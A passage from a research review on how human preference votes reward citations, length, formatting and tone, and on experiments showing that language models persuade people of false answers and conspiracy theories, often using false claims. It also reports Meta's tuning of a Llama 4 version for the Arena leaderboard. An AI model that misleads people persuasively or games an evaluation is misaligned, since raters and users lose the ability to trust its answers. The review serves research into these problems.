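Here s is the general strength of the model that wrote each answer, d is the difference between the two answers in some feature, such as the number of irrelevant citations, and β is the coefficient that best fits the votes. The researchers normalized the differences, which usually means dividing them by their standard deviation, a measure of how much they typically vary. On that reading, β tells us how much the odds of winning change when the difference between the answers grows by one standard deviation. If two equally strong models would otherwise each win half the time, the coefficients correspond to these chances:

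| Feature on which one answer leads by one standard deviation | Coefficient | Its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58.3% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55.2% |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 57.2% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | 56.7% |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | No clear change |

Irrelevant citations were associated with almost as large an advantage in votes as supporting ones. If the citations caused this advantage, a model trained on these votes would gain about as much from adding irrelevant citations as from adding supporting ones, which are harder to find.

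Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational. They also don't report controlling for length when they estimated the citation coefficients, although longer answers have more claims to cite and length had the largest coefficient, 0.334. If raters cared only about length, the number of citations would still show a coefficient of about 0.334 times its correlation with length, so a correlation of 0.63 would be enough to produce the observed 0.209.

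The nearly equal coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27 are also per standard deviation, not per citation. If most citations are supporting, their number probably varies more between answers than the number of irrelevant ones, so one irrelevant citation would go with a larger gain than one supporting citation. The result for contradicting citations is hard to interpret because they are probably uncommon, and a regression can't precisely estimate the effect of a rare feature. The result gives no sign that raters penalized contradictions, but it doesn't show that they ignored them either.

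### Experts who preferred fewer citations

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, found that raters with scientific training preferred answers with fewer citations. They analysed two collections of votes on answers to scientific questions. SciArena provided 12,249 comparisons of answers from 23 models, judged by 102 researchers. ResearchQA provided 169 comparisons, judged by 31 annotators with doctoral-level training. Raters in both could access the cited sources.

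The analysis separated the number of citations from their diversity, which Hou and colleagues measured as

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Eight citations of a single source have a diversity of 0. Eight citations spread evenly over four sources have a diversity of 2, and so do four citations of four different sources. The regression also controlled for length and for how much of an answer's content was missing from the other answer. For SciArena, it allowed for differences between models and between kinds of question.

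The table shows the percentage-point change in an answer's chance of winning when its lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation.

| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Mismatched references | Not measured | −10.1 |
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| Content missing from the other answer | +4.2 | −0.2 (not significant) |

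A mismatched reference is a citation in the text with no entry in the reference list, or an entry that the text never cites. Raters can see this without opening a source, so the penalty shows that they noticed careless referencing, but not that they checked whether the sources supported the claims. Hou and colleagues did not measure such support, so their results don't conflict with the finding that irrelevant citations were associated with more votes.

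The SciArena estimates are more trustworthy because they come from far more votes. Even so, the effect of diversity is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 3.5 points, while the interval for the number of citations is −5.3 to −1.8. Every ResearchQA comparison is between the same two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If raters preferred one of them for some other reason, the way it cites sources could wrongly appear to be the cause.

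### Why the votes differ

In Search Arena, a lead of one standard deviation in the number of citations was associated with a gain of about 5 points, but in SciArena it was associated with a loss of 3.5. Part of the difference comes from what the two regressions measure. Hou and colleagues estimated the effect of more citations with diversity held constant, which largely means citing the same sources more often. Adding a new source raises both the number and the diversity of citations. If both rise by one standard deviation, the combined effect is a loss of about 1.8 points in SciArena and a gain of about 5 in ResearchQA. Experts may therefore dislike repeated citations more than additional sources.

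SciArena and Search Arena also differed in how models obtained their sources. In SciArena, both models answered from the same retrieved documents, so a longer list of citations did not mean that a model had found more. In Search Arena, each system did its own search, so more citations could be a sign of a wider search. Perplexity's Sonar Pro won 63.9% of its comparisons when it could take in a large amount of search material and 57.6% with a medium amount. Raters may have been responding to the extra information rather than to the citations that came with it.

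Controls for length and content could explain some of the remaining gap. Length had a very large effect in ResearchQA, so omitting it from the analysis could easily have made raters appear to prefer citations. In SciArena, the preference for fewer citations probably doesn't depend on controlling for length, which made little difference. Fitting Hou and colleagues' regression to the public Search Arena votes would show how much of the citation effect remains.

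The types of question asked make the disagreement harder to explain. Only about a fifth of Search Arena requests were simple factual lookups. Users' preference for answers with more citations was strongest for requests for analysis and not significant for requests for practical guidance. Questions about the scientific literature have more in common with requests for analysis.

Expertise may affect how raters judge citations, but nobody has tested this by comparing experts and ordinary users on the same answers. Miroyan and colleagues asked three experts to judge 100 of the Search Arena comparisons. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The remaining differences could reflect different tastes in citations or ordinary disagreement about what makes an answer good.

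Of these explanations, access to sources matters most for wrong answers, because a rater who reads the source can detect a false claim. But the SciArena and ResearchQA raters differed from Search Arena users in both training and working conditions, so the votes can't separate the effect of access from that of expertise. Raters who have access also may not read the sources. Hou and colleagues warn that experts use shortcuts too, and recommend giving raters explicit criteria for citations and tools that show the relevant passages.

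### Random citations

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the citation itself. In its experiment, 303 participants each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own choice and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers were at most three sentences long. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. Of those who saw citations, 110 got valid ones, which were the top Google results for the text of the answer, and 87 got random ones, which came from earlier participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a number and showed its web address only when the participant moved the mouse over it.

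Answers with citations earned more trust than answers without them, and five citations earned no more than one. Random citations earned less trust than valid ones, though Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust.

Participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Hovering showed only the address, so they can have read a source for even fewer answers. Sah and colleagues found that people seldom gave up a lottery ticket to learn how accurate their adviser was, but checking here took only a mouse movement. When participants did check a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could be due to chance. An irrelevant citation therefore gave no detectable advantage once people had looked at it. This doesn't prove that checking removed the advantage,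 since people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check.

The low rate of checking also raises a question about the difference in trust between answers with random and valid citations. The two kinds of citation look identical until someone hovers over them. If only people who hovered could react to whether citations were valid, the gap among checked answers would have to be about ten times the overall gap. Alternatively, the group with random citations may have been less trusting from the start. The analysis also treated about 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so the differences look more certain than they are. The experiment supports the idea that an unread citation raises trust, but it can't show whether the effect is larger for wrong answers, because Ding and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were right.

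### Claims that people want cited

People want citations more for some claims than for others. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed 402 participants pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which of the two should have a citation. They grouped the sentences into eight categories using labels from Wikipedia's editors, and analysed 2,596 pairs. Participants favoured medical sentences over every other category, choosing them from 57% of the time against technical jargon to 76% against vague statements. They chose sentences containing numbers 61.9% of the time, but sentences containing people's names 51.7% of the time, barely more than chance.

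These are claims where a mistake can do harm or where a reader can't easily judge the answer by common sense. A citation may therefore reassure raters most on the claims they are least able to check, such as a false statistic. Ando and Harada asked where people wanted citations, but did not test whether citations changed people's judgment of a claim.

All 11 language models tested picked sentences with numbers less often than people did, at rates from 48.0% to 61.6%. Most also strongly favoured sentences that Wikipedia's editors had marked as needing a citation, which Ando and Harada attribute to the models' training data. Llama 70B chose these sentences 74.8% of the time, compared with 58.7% for people. The best model matched the human choice on 62.7% of pairs. That may be better than it sounds, since only one person judged each pair and nobody knows how often two people would agree.

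### Model judges and the appearance of a reference

Model judges and human raters have different citation preferences. Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs of answers to four openly available models, which could not open the sources. On SciArena, all four favoured diverse citations, by 5 to 7 points per standard deviation compared with 1.8 for people. The models disagreed on the number of citations. Skywork, the only one trained specifically to predict preferences, penalized additional citations by 12.8 points, while Gemma and Qwen showed no significant preference. On ResearchQA, none of the four significantly penalized the mismatched references that human raters disliked.

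The model judges reacted much more to references that looked wrong than to links that led to the wrong page. The researchers altered the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and left its text unchanged. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the publication years lowered the judges' preference for that answer by 6 to 20 points. Wrong years in the past lowered it more than impossible years in the future did. Swapping the web addresses between references, so that each title led to the wrong page, lowered preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for only two of the judges.

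## Length, formatting and tone in large sets of preference votes

Raters also respond to an answer's length, layout and friendly tone. The main public source of votes for studying these features is Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. Like Search Arena, it collects votes between the answers of two anonymous models and ranks the models by those votes. One of Arena's own studies covered 355,575 of these comparisons from May to December 2024.

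### Separating a model's strength from its style

To measure the effect of style, researchers first describe each answer's style in numbers. A program can count the words. It can also count headings, list items and bold phrases, because models mark them in Markdown, a notation in which a hash sign at the start of a line makes a heading. Tone is harder to count, so researchers usually ask a language model to label it.

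LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the research group that then ran the site used such counts. For each feature, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers by their total:

d = (feature in A − feature in B) / (feature in A + feature in B).

Twenty extra tokens matter much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (a normalized difference d of 0.33 in size) than between answers of 500 and 520 (d = 0.02). LMSYS added these normalized differences to the Bradley-Terry model, so that the regression estimates a weight γ for each style feature alongside each model's strength s. Miroyan and colleagues later did the same with citations.

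A made-up example with one style term shows how this works. Models A and B meet in 1,000 votes, and d is 1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is. A writes the longer answer 800 times and wins 70% of those votes. B writes the longer answer 200 times, and A wins 50% of those. A therefore wins 66% of all the votes. The regression has to satisfy two equations:

s(A) − s(B) + γ = ln(70/30) = 0.85

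s(A) − s(B) − γ = ln(50/50) = 0

Solving gives 0.42 for both the difference in strength and γ. If the two answers were equally long, A would win σ(0.42), or about 60%, of the votes. A's longer answers therefore account for about 6 of the 16 points by which A beats an even split.

The regression can't show why raters preferred the longer answers. If A wrote more because it worked through each problem and got it right, the regression would still attribute the gain to length and lower A's score. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the same example, a step-by-step explanation that makes an answer both longer and better.

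### How the adjustment changed the leaderboard

LMSYS adjusted for four features. The last column shows the coefficients as chances of winning, calculated as for citations and again assuming that the researchers normalized by the standard deviation.

| Feature | Coefficient, formatting only | Coefficient, all four features | Chance of winning, all four features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Not included | 0.249 | 56.2% |
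| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 50.8% |
| Headings | 0.044 | 0.024 | 50.6% |
| Bold text | 0.056 | 0.019 | 50.5% |

Length had by far the largest effect. The coefficient for lists fell by almost three quarters once the regression included length. Much of the apparent preference for lists was therefore a preference for long answers, which tend to contain more lists.

Even modest effects can move a model several places when its rivals have similar scores. After the full adjustment, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. ChatGPT-4o stayed first. Adjusting for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus to 14th, while adjusting for formatting alone moved it to 8th. The ranking on difficult questions changed similarly, with GPT-4o mini falling from 4th to 11th. LMSYS also writes that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially,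 but the model stays in 6th place overall in LMSYS's table.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji count and tone to the analysis. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled each answer's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Before any adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. In the full regression, the coefficients were 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral one and −0.043 for a negative one, compared with 0.238 for length. Much of the raw advantage of positive answers therefore probably came from their length, their formatting and the strength of the models that wrote them. The coefficient for emojis was practically zero, at −0.004.

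Very negative answers were an exception, beating neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests this happened when users asked for abuse, with requests such as "Roast me". In those cases, an adjustment that treats tone as style removes part of the content the user asked for.

The site still maintains style-adjusted scores. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which accompanied the release of 140,000 conversations from 2025, uses them, and the site's public data include a separate style-adjusted table for text models. In *Text style control is out of sync*, a Hugging Face thread, a user noticed that Gemini 3.5 Flash was in the site's top ten but missing from that table, and a staff member updated the table by hand. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records more models joining the text leaderboard in October 2026. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that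 also adjusts for style.

### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

Llama 4 shows what a developer can gain by tuning a model for these votes. When Meta announced the Llama 4 models in April 2025, it wrote that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, according to the text reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. That score put it in second place, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, as *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports. Meta released a different version to the public.

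In a statement that Willison (2025) also reproduced, LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the site's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and said that it was updating its policies and would add the public version to the leaderboard. The public version ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

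In a statement to TechCrunch, quoted by AiNews, Meta called the entry "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena". Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LM Arena did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had included "Experimental" in the entry's name. But readers were not told that the score did not apply to the model they could download.

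In the published comparisons, the experimental version consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). It also dropped in rank when LMArena adjusted for style and tone. But style may not explain the whole gap between 2nd and 32nd place, because the two versions were tuned differently, which could also have changed how helpful or accurate their answers were. The votes record only which answer people preferred.

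### Finding features without a list

A regression of this kind can only detect features that someone thought to measure. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method that finds features automatically. They converted each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each difference using only a few active features. The network learned 32 features for each collection of votes, with about four active in a typical pair.

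To interpret each feature, the researchers showed GPT-5 pairs of answers in which the feature was especially strong and asked for a short description. A smaller model used that description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept a feature only if the labels matched its values better than chance. They then estimated how each remaining feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in word count constant.

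In the Arena votes, 22 features passed the check, and seven significantly predicted which answer won. Answers with Markdown formatting won 19 percentage points more often. Refusals won 31 points less often, and answers that avoided sexual content or roleplay won 14 points less often. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one model had correctly declined a toxic request and the other had often produced unsafe content. Raters overwhelmingly chose the second model's answer.

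The refusal votes also affected a reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on the Arena data. On a safety test where random guessing would score 25%, the model chose the right answer 8.9% of the time. When the researchers reversed the 1,000 votes in which the refusal feature was strongest, its score rose to 46.2%, and its other scores did not fall significantly. The errors concerned safety rather than factual accuracy, but they show a reward model learning to prefer bad answers because raters did.

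The few features the method found predicted the winners of Arena votes almost as well as a reward model given the full answers, with an AUC of 0.700 compared with 0.716. Neither prediction is very accurate, and several of the features concern content more than presentation.

Raters' preferences also differ between collections. Arena users strongly preferred an informal tone, which PRISM's raters disliked more than any other feature the researchers compared. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 points less often. Definitive, unhedged answers won 8 points more often on Reddit, but in PRISM, where people discussed subjects such as abortion and religion, answers that asserted definitive opinions won 8 points less often. The penalty for hedging found in the experiments on tone therefore doesn't apply to every subject.

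### Editing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, changed one feature of an answer at a time and asked people which version they preferred. The features were length, list structure, technical jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each one, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Raters compared these two rewrites, rather than comparing either with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both versions. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Most were American and British crowdworkers, but the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because these required knowledge of the field.

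The table compares how often people and four reward models preferred the version with more of the feature. The reward models were trained on Skywork preference data.

| Feature added | People preferred it | Reward models preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| List structure | About 90% | 89.5% |
| Agreement with the user | About 50% | Slightly less often than people |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Technical jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |

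People disliked longer answers here, although length was the feature that won the most votes on Arena. This is probably because GPT-4o was told to make the answers longer without changing anything else, so the extra words added no information. Longer answers on Arena usually contain more information, and voters may have been rewarding that. The crowdworkers also had to justify each choice in writing, which may have made them read more carefully than ordinary Arena visitors.

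Each percentage comes from fewer than 100 pairs, so small differences mean little. The test of list structure may also be flawed, because the paper's appendix gives the same prompt for removing structure as for removing flattery. This may be a copying mistake, but if the researchers used that prompt, the versions meant to be plain may have kept some of their structure.

The reward models preferred padding and jargon much more than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for a cause in 2,500 examples from the training data. When only one answer used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list, it won 65.5%. They suggest that reward models turn such slight imbalances into strong preferences. Further training on examples in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost reduced disagreement with people by 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. The changes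 for length, structure and agreement with the user were small and could have been due to chance.

### Which features matter most

The studies used different measures, so only figures in the same column of the next table can be compared directly. The first column is based on LMArena's 2025 regression, on the assumption that LMArena normalized every feature by its standard deviation.

| Feature | Chance of winning with a lead of one standard deviation, Arena | Change in win rate when present, Arena | People preferred the edited version |
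|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 55.9% | Held constant | 33.7% |
| Headings, lists, bold text | 50.3% to 50.7% each | +19 points | About 90% (lists) |
| Very positive tone | 50.7% | No estimate | Not tested |
| Emojis | 49.9% | No estimate | Not tested |
| Agreement with the user | Not tested | No estimate | About 50% |
| Technical jargon | Not tested | No estimate | 20.9% |

Length has the largest effect in the Arena regression, far ahead of formatting and tone. Formatting looks much more important in the other two columns. LMArena split the effect of formatting among three overlapping features and measured each per standard deviation, while Movva and colleagues estimated the combined effect of having formatting when the other answer has little or none. Their regression also did not control for which model wrote each answer, so if stronger models format more, some of the 19 points reflects the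 models' strength. The edited pairs avoid this problem and also show that people like lists. The evidence that people reward formatting is therefore better than the evidence that they reward length for its own sake.

### Votes without correctness labels

Almost none of these votes come with a record of which answer was right. LMArena's own examples of tone show how easily the analysis can miss errors. Its example of a neutral answer claims that each word in a sentence is one letter longer than the last, but the sentence breaks the pattern at the second word, which has three letters. Its example of a negative answer concludes that a girl has seven sisters when she has one. Gemini was asked to label only the tone, so neither error affected the regression.

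Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those on mathematics and coding, because they thought correctness might dominate those votes. Their results therefore come from questions where an answer is seldom simply wrong.

Adding a term for correctness to the regression would supply the missing information. Suppose that one of two answers is right and that δ is the advantage this gives it. If the answers are equally long and raters choose the right one 75% of the time, δ is 1.10. A wrong answer that is longer by one standard deviation would then win σ(0.249 − 1.10), or 30% of the votes, instead of 25%. But if raters can barely check the answers and choose the right one only 55% of the time, δ is 0.20, and the same extra length would give the wrong answer 51% of the votes. These figures assume that length helps right and wrong answers equally, which nobody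 can confirm from unlabelled votes. They show that even a modest preference for length can decide the vote when raters can barely tell which answer is right.

None of the 2025 and 2026 analyses of Arena votes described here estimated δ. Miroyan and colleagues came closest by checking citations, but a claim supported by its citation can still be false. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had a model write answers with deliberate flaws, so they knew which answers were wrong without needing labels. Crowdworkers, experts and language models compared the answers and rated those with factual errors more favourably than those that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Because the errors were planted, the experiment can't show how often ordinary votes reward a wrong answer.

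## Experiments on whether true claims persuade better than false ones

Experiments on persuasion can use questions with known answers, unlike most collections of preference votes. Researchers tell a persuader which answer to defend and can then measure the truth advantage, which is how much more often arguments for true claims persuade than arguments for false ones.

Suppose an adviser always argues against a person's first answer, and that answer is right half of the time. The adviser succeeds with probability T when defending the true answer and F when defending the false one. After the conversation, the person is right with probability

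½ × T + ½ × (1 − F) = ½ + ½ × (T − F).

With T at 60% and F at 40%, the conversation raises accuracy from 50% to 60%. A more persuasive adviser with T at 90% and F at 70% also leaves people right 60% of the time, because the gap is still 20 points. If T stays at 90% but F rises to 88%, accuracy is only 51%. A model that argues well therefore still helps raters if T − F is large. If T − F is small, the model misleads raters about as well as it informs them, and their approval is weak evidence that an answer is correct. T − F measures discrimination among people who initially disagreed with the adviser.

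### Advisers who defend an assigned answer

Jones and colleagues coded advisers' tactics in conversations from four experiments that also measured the truth advantage. The researchers wrote 30 questions with two possible answers each. One was whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe takes a rock out of the canoe and puts it in the pool. It falls, because the rock displaces its own weight in water while it is in the canoe, but only its own volume once it sinks. Students who tried out the questions got 47% right.

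Participants answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% (a guess) to 100% (certain). They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" for up to five minutes each and answered again. The instructions warned that the adviser might not always be correct. In the first four conversations, the adviser established a track record by defending the right answer every time, half of the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

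| Experiment | People who made the decisions | Told the right answer after each conversation | Adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | GPT-4.5 |
| 2 | 128 students | No | GPT-4.5 |
| 3 | 420 students | About half of them | GPT-4.5, in conversation or as a one-line hint |
| 4 | 263 adults recruited online | Yes | GPT-5 or another participant |

The planned tests gave mixed results. In the last conversation of Experiment 1, the model succeeded 76% of the time when it defended the true answer and 82% when it defended the false one, a difference that could be due to chance. Experiment 2 also showed no advantage for true claims in the last conversation. Experiment 4 did show one, mostly among human advisers.

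Jones and colleagues then pooled the four experiments. They used only conversations in which the adviser's record did not depend on whether its current answer was true, namely each participant's first conversation and the last conversation in Experiments 1, 2 and 4. The table covers the 677 of these in which the adviser was a model and the participant initially disagreed with its answer.

| Conversations | Average initial confidence | Success with true answers | Success with false answers | Truth advantage |
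|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 82% | 60% | 22 points |
| Last | 47% | 81% | 78% | 3 points |
| Both | 65% | 81% | 71% | 10 points |

By the formula above, if people start out right half of the time, a truth advantage of 10 points would raise their accuracy to 55%.

The difference between first and last conversations probably comes from participants' confidence. For the first conversations, the researchers chose questions participants felt sure about, and in Experiments 1 and 2 they saved the questions participants felt least sure about for last. In a statistical model fitted to all 677 conversations, the estimated truth advantage is about 1 point for people who were 50% confident and about 17 points for people who were 90% confident.

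Almost all of this change comes from people who started out right. The model talked 82% of them out of the right answer when they were 50% confident, compared with 60% when they were 90% confident. Among people who started out wrong, the share it persuaded to switch to the right answer fell only from 83% to 77% over the same range. This is probably because people who are confidently right often know something that contradicts a false argument, while people who are confidently wrong know less that contradicts a true one.

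Participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People also tend to ask language models about things they don't already know, so many of their questions probably fall in the range where the truth advantage was close to zero.

The advantage of true claims also seems to depend on argument. In Experiment 3, some participants saw only a message claiming that a particular answer was correct, with no reasons. Among participants who got no feedback, these hints persuaded 25% of those who disagreed when the hint was true and 32% when it was false, while conversations persuaded 81% and 48%. True answers therefore did not persuade people simply because they looked more plausible once someone had named them. However, these figures come from the first four conversations, in which an adviser was either always right or always wrong,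 so its record could have affected the result.

### Trust in an adviser that is always wrong

Even if a false argument succeeds once, people might learn to distrust its source. The table shows how often the model persuaded participants in the last conversation, depending on what it had defended in the first four. The figures for Experiment 3 leave out the hints.

| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
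|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

Participants who learned the right answer after each conversation relied much less on an adviser that had misled them. Those who got no feedback followed it about as readily as one that had always been right, and neither difference in the rows without feedback is statistically significant. The rates in Experiment 3 are lower because its last question was always the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Without feedback, the adviser still talked 44% of participants out of an answer they had been almost certain of.

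Feedback didn't remove the adviser's influence entirely. In Experiment 1, participants rated the adviser that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still adopted its last answer. About 40% would have been expected to switch by chance, because the researchers had picked the question each person felt least sure about.

Participants without feedback noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, an adviser that was always wrong persuaded 53% of those who disagreed, compared with 83% for one that was always right. Afterwards, participants estimated that the wrong adviser had made more incorrect statements. But noticing errors did not make them more resistant in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. Even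 with feedback, participants did not distinguish between an adviser that made mistakes and one with instructions to mislead them.

Trust in the models was high from the beginning, and a good record barely increased it. In Experiment 4, the model persuaded 83% of participants who disagreed with it in their first conversation and 90% in the last conversation after a perfect record, which was not a significant rise. *Advice taking in decision making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000), which Jones and colleagues cite, found that people can learn an adviser's quality without feedback. Its participants guessed the years of historical events and received advice in the form of a year and a range. A wild guess or a very wide range may have exposed a poor adviser, whereas a model's arguments for its answer may hide such signs.

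### Human and model advisers

In Experiment 4, participants ended up choosing the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% when it was another participant. The next table shows success in the last conversation.

| Adviser | True answers | False answers | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 65% | 33% | 32 points |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 15 points |

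GPT-5 persuaded people of false answers almost as often as human advisers persuaded them of true ones. Human advisers persuaded people of true answers more often than false ones, and this advantage was statistically significant. GPT-5 also did better with true answers, but its advantage narrowly missed significance. The difference between the two advantages could also be due to chance, so the experiment can't establish that truth helps models less than it helps people.

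The human advisers seem to have had trouble arguing for what they believed to be false. They had answered each question before the researchers assigned them a side. When they argued against their own initial answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if the assigned answer was true and 26% if it was false. When they defended their own answer, the rates were 56% and 43%. Some of the advantage that true claims have in ordinary conversation may therefore come from people's difficulty lying convincingly, and that difficulty does little to protect a rater from a fluent model.

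A good record helped only the models. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one, while human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%. Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisers who lacked knowledge of a topic could not explain even a correct answer well. Their explanations of true answers often contained false statements, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's.

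Length may matter mainly because longer messages hold more factual claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the number of checkable claims accounted for much of AI systems' advantage over expert human persuaders. The number of these claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than word count was, and it also predicted which human persuaders did better. This is a correlation, but it suggests why true claims have only a small advantage among unsure people. A false argument can contain as many checkable claims as a true one, and people have little chance to check them during a conversation.

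### Paid persuaders and quiz answers

Unlike Jones and colleagues, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid participants extra for being right and for persuading others in *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. In their main study, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-option questions and earned more for correct answers. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 human persuaders, who earned more when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. The researchers randomly chose whether the persuader should promote the right or wrong answer to each question.

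People paired with Claude chose the answer it promoted 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. These gaps of 43 and 50 points overstate how much more persuasive the true claims were, because many people would have chosen the right answer anyway. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, and some questions were easy, such as whether the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong or Lassie Armstrong.

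The accuracy figures allow a fairer comparison. In the table, an accepted answer is one that matches the person's final choice. The rows without a persuader show how often people chose the right and wrong options on their own. The second study, with DeepSeek v3, used some different questions and had its own group of people who took the quiz alone.

| Study and persuader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
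|---|---|---|---|
| Main study, no persuader | 70.2% | 29.8% | 40.4 points |
| Main study, paid human | 78.0% | 37.6% | 40.4 points |
| Main study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 44.9% | 37.5 points |
| Second study, no persuader | 75.3% | 24.7% | 50.6 points |
| Second study, DeepSeek v3 | 83.6% | 42.2% | 41.4 points |

(Accuracy with a truthful Claude is lower than the 88.6% who followed it, probably because the quiz included forecasts. For those, the persuader promoted the outcome that seemed likelier, which may not have happened.)

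Claude raised people's acceptance of right answers by 12.2 points and of wrong ones by 15.1. Its effect on their ability to tell the two apart was small enough to be due to chance, while DeepSeek's was larger. Neither model improved that ability, though each made people more accurate when it argued for the right answer.

These results are compatible with a truth advantage, because a persuader can have a clear one and still do as much harm as good when most people start out right. Only 29.8% of unaided answers were wrong, so a truthful persuader had few answers to correct, while a deceptive one could try to change the other 70.2%. If persuasion only moved people towards the persuader's side, Claude corrected 12.2 of the 29.8 points of wrong answers, or 41%, and overturned 15.1 of the 70.2 points of right ones, or 22%. On that assumption, its truth advantage was about 19 points, compared with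 15 for the human persuaders and 10 for DeepSeek.

Claude also became less persuasive as the quiz went on. It began about 13 points more persuasive than the human persuaders and lost about one point per question, though the decline was significant only when it promoted wrong answers. After participants had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6% before. Human persuaders saw no such drop. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, by contrast, people without feedback never turned against a bad adviser. Perhaps the quiz was easy enough for people to catch an obvious falsehood and remember it, which the canoe puzzles seldom allowed.

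Liu and colleagues also looked for language features that might explain Claude's advantage over the human persuaders. Claude wrote about 70 words per conversation, compared with 14 for humans, and used more "maximizers", words such as "absolutely", "completely" and "definitely". When the researchers analyzed several features together, only maximizers significantly accounted for some of Claude's advantage, while length, hedging and emotional tone did not. The analysis was exploratory, and maximizers may be a proxy for unmeasured features of the writing.

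### Arguments for and against conspiracy theories

People rarely care about the subjects of quiz questions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. A language model then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated its likelihood again. A fact-checking model classified 91% of the theories in the first three studies as false.

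The table gives the average change in belief and the share of false statements among the models' checkable claims when they argued for a theory. Each of the first three rows is a separate study, and the other three models come from a fourth.

| Model | Change after arguments for the theory | Change after arguments against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
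| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

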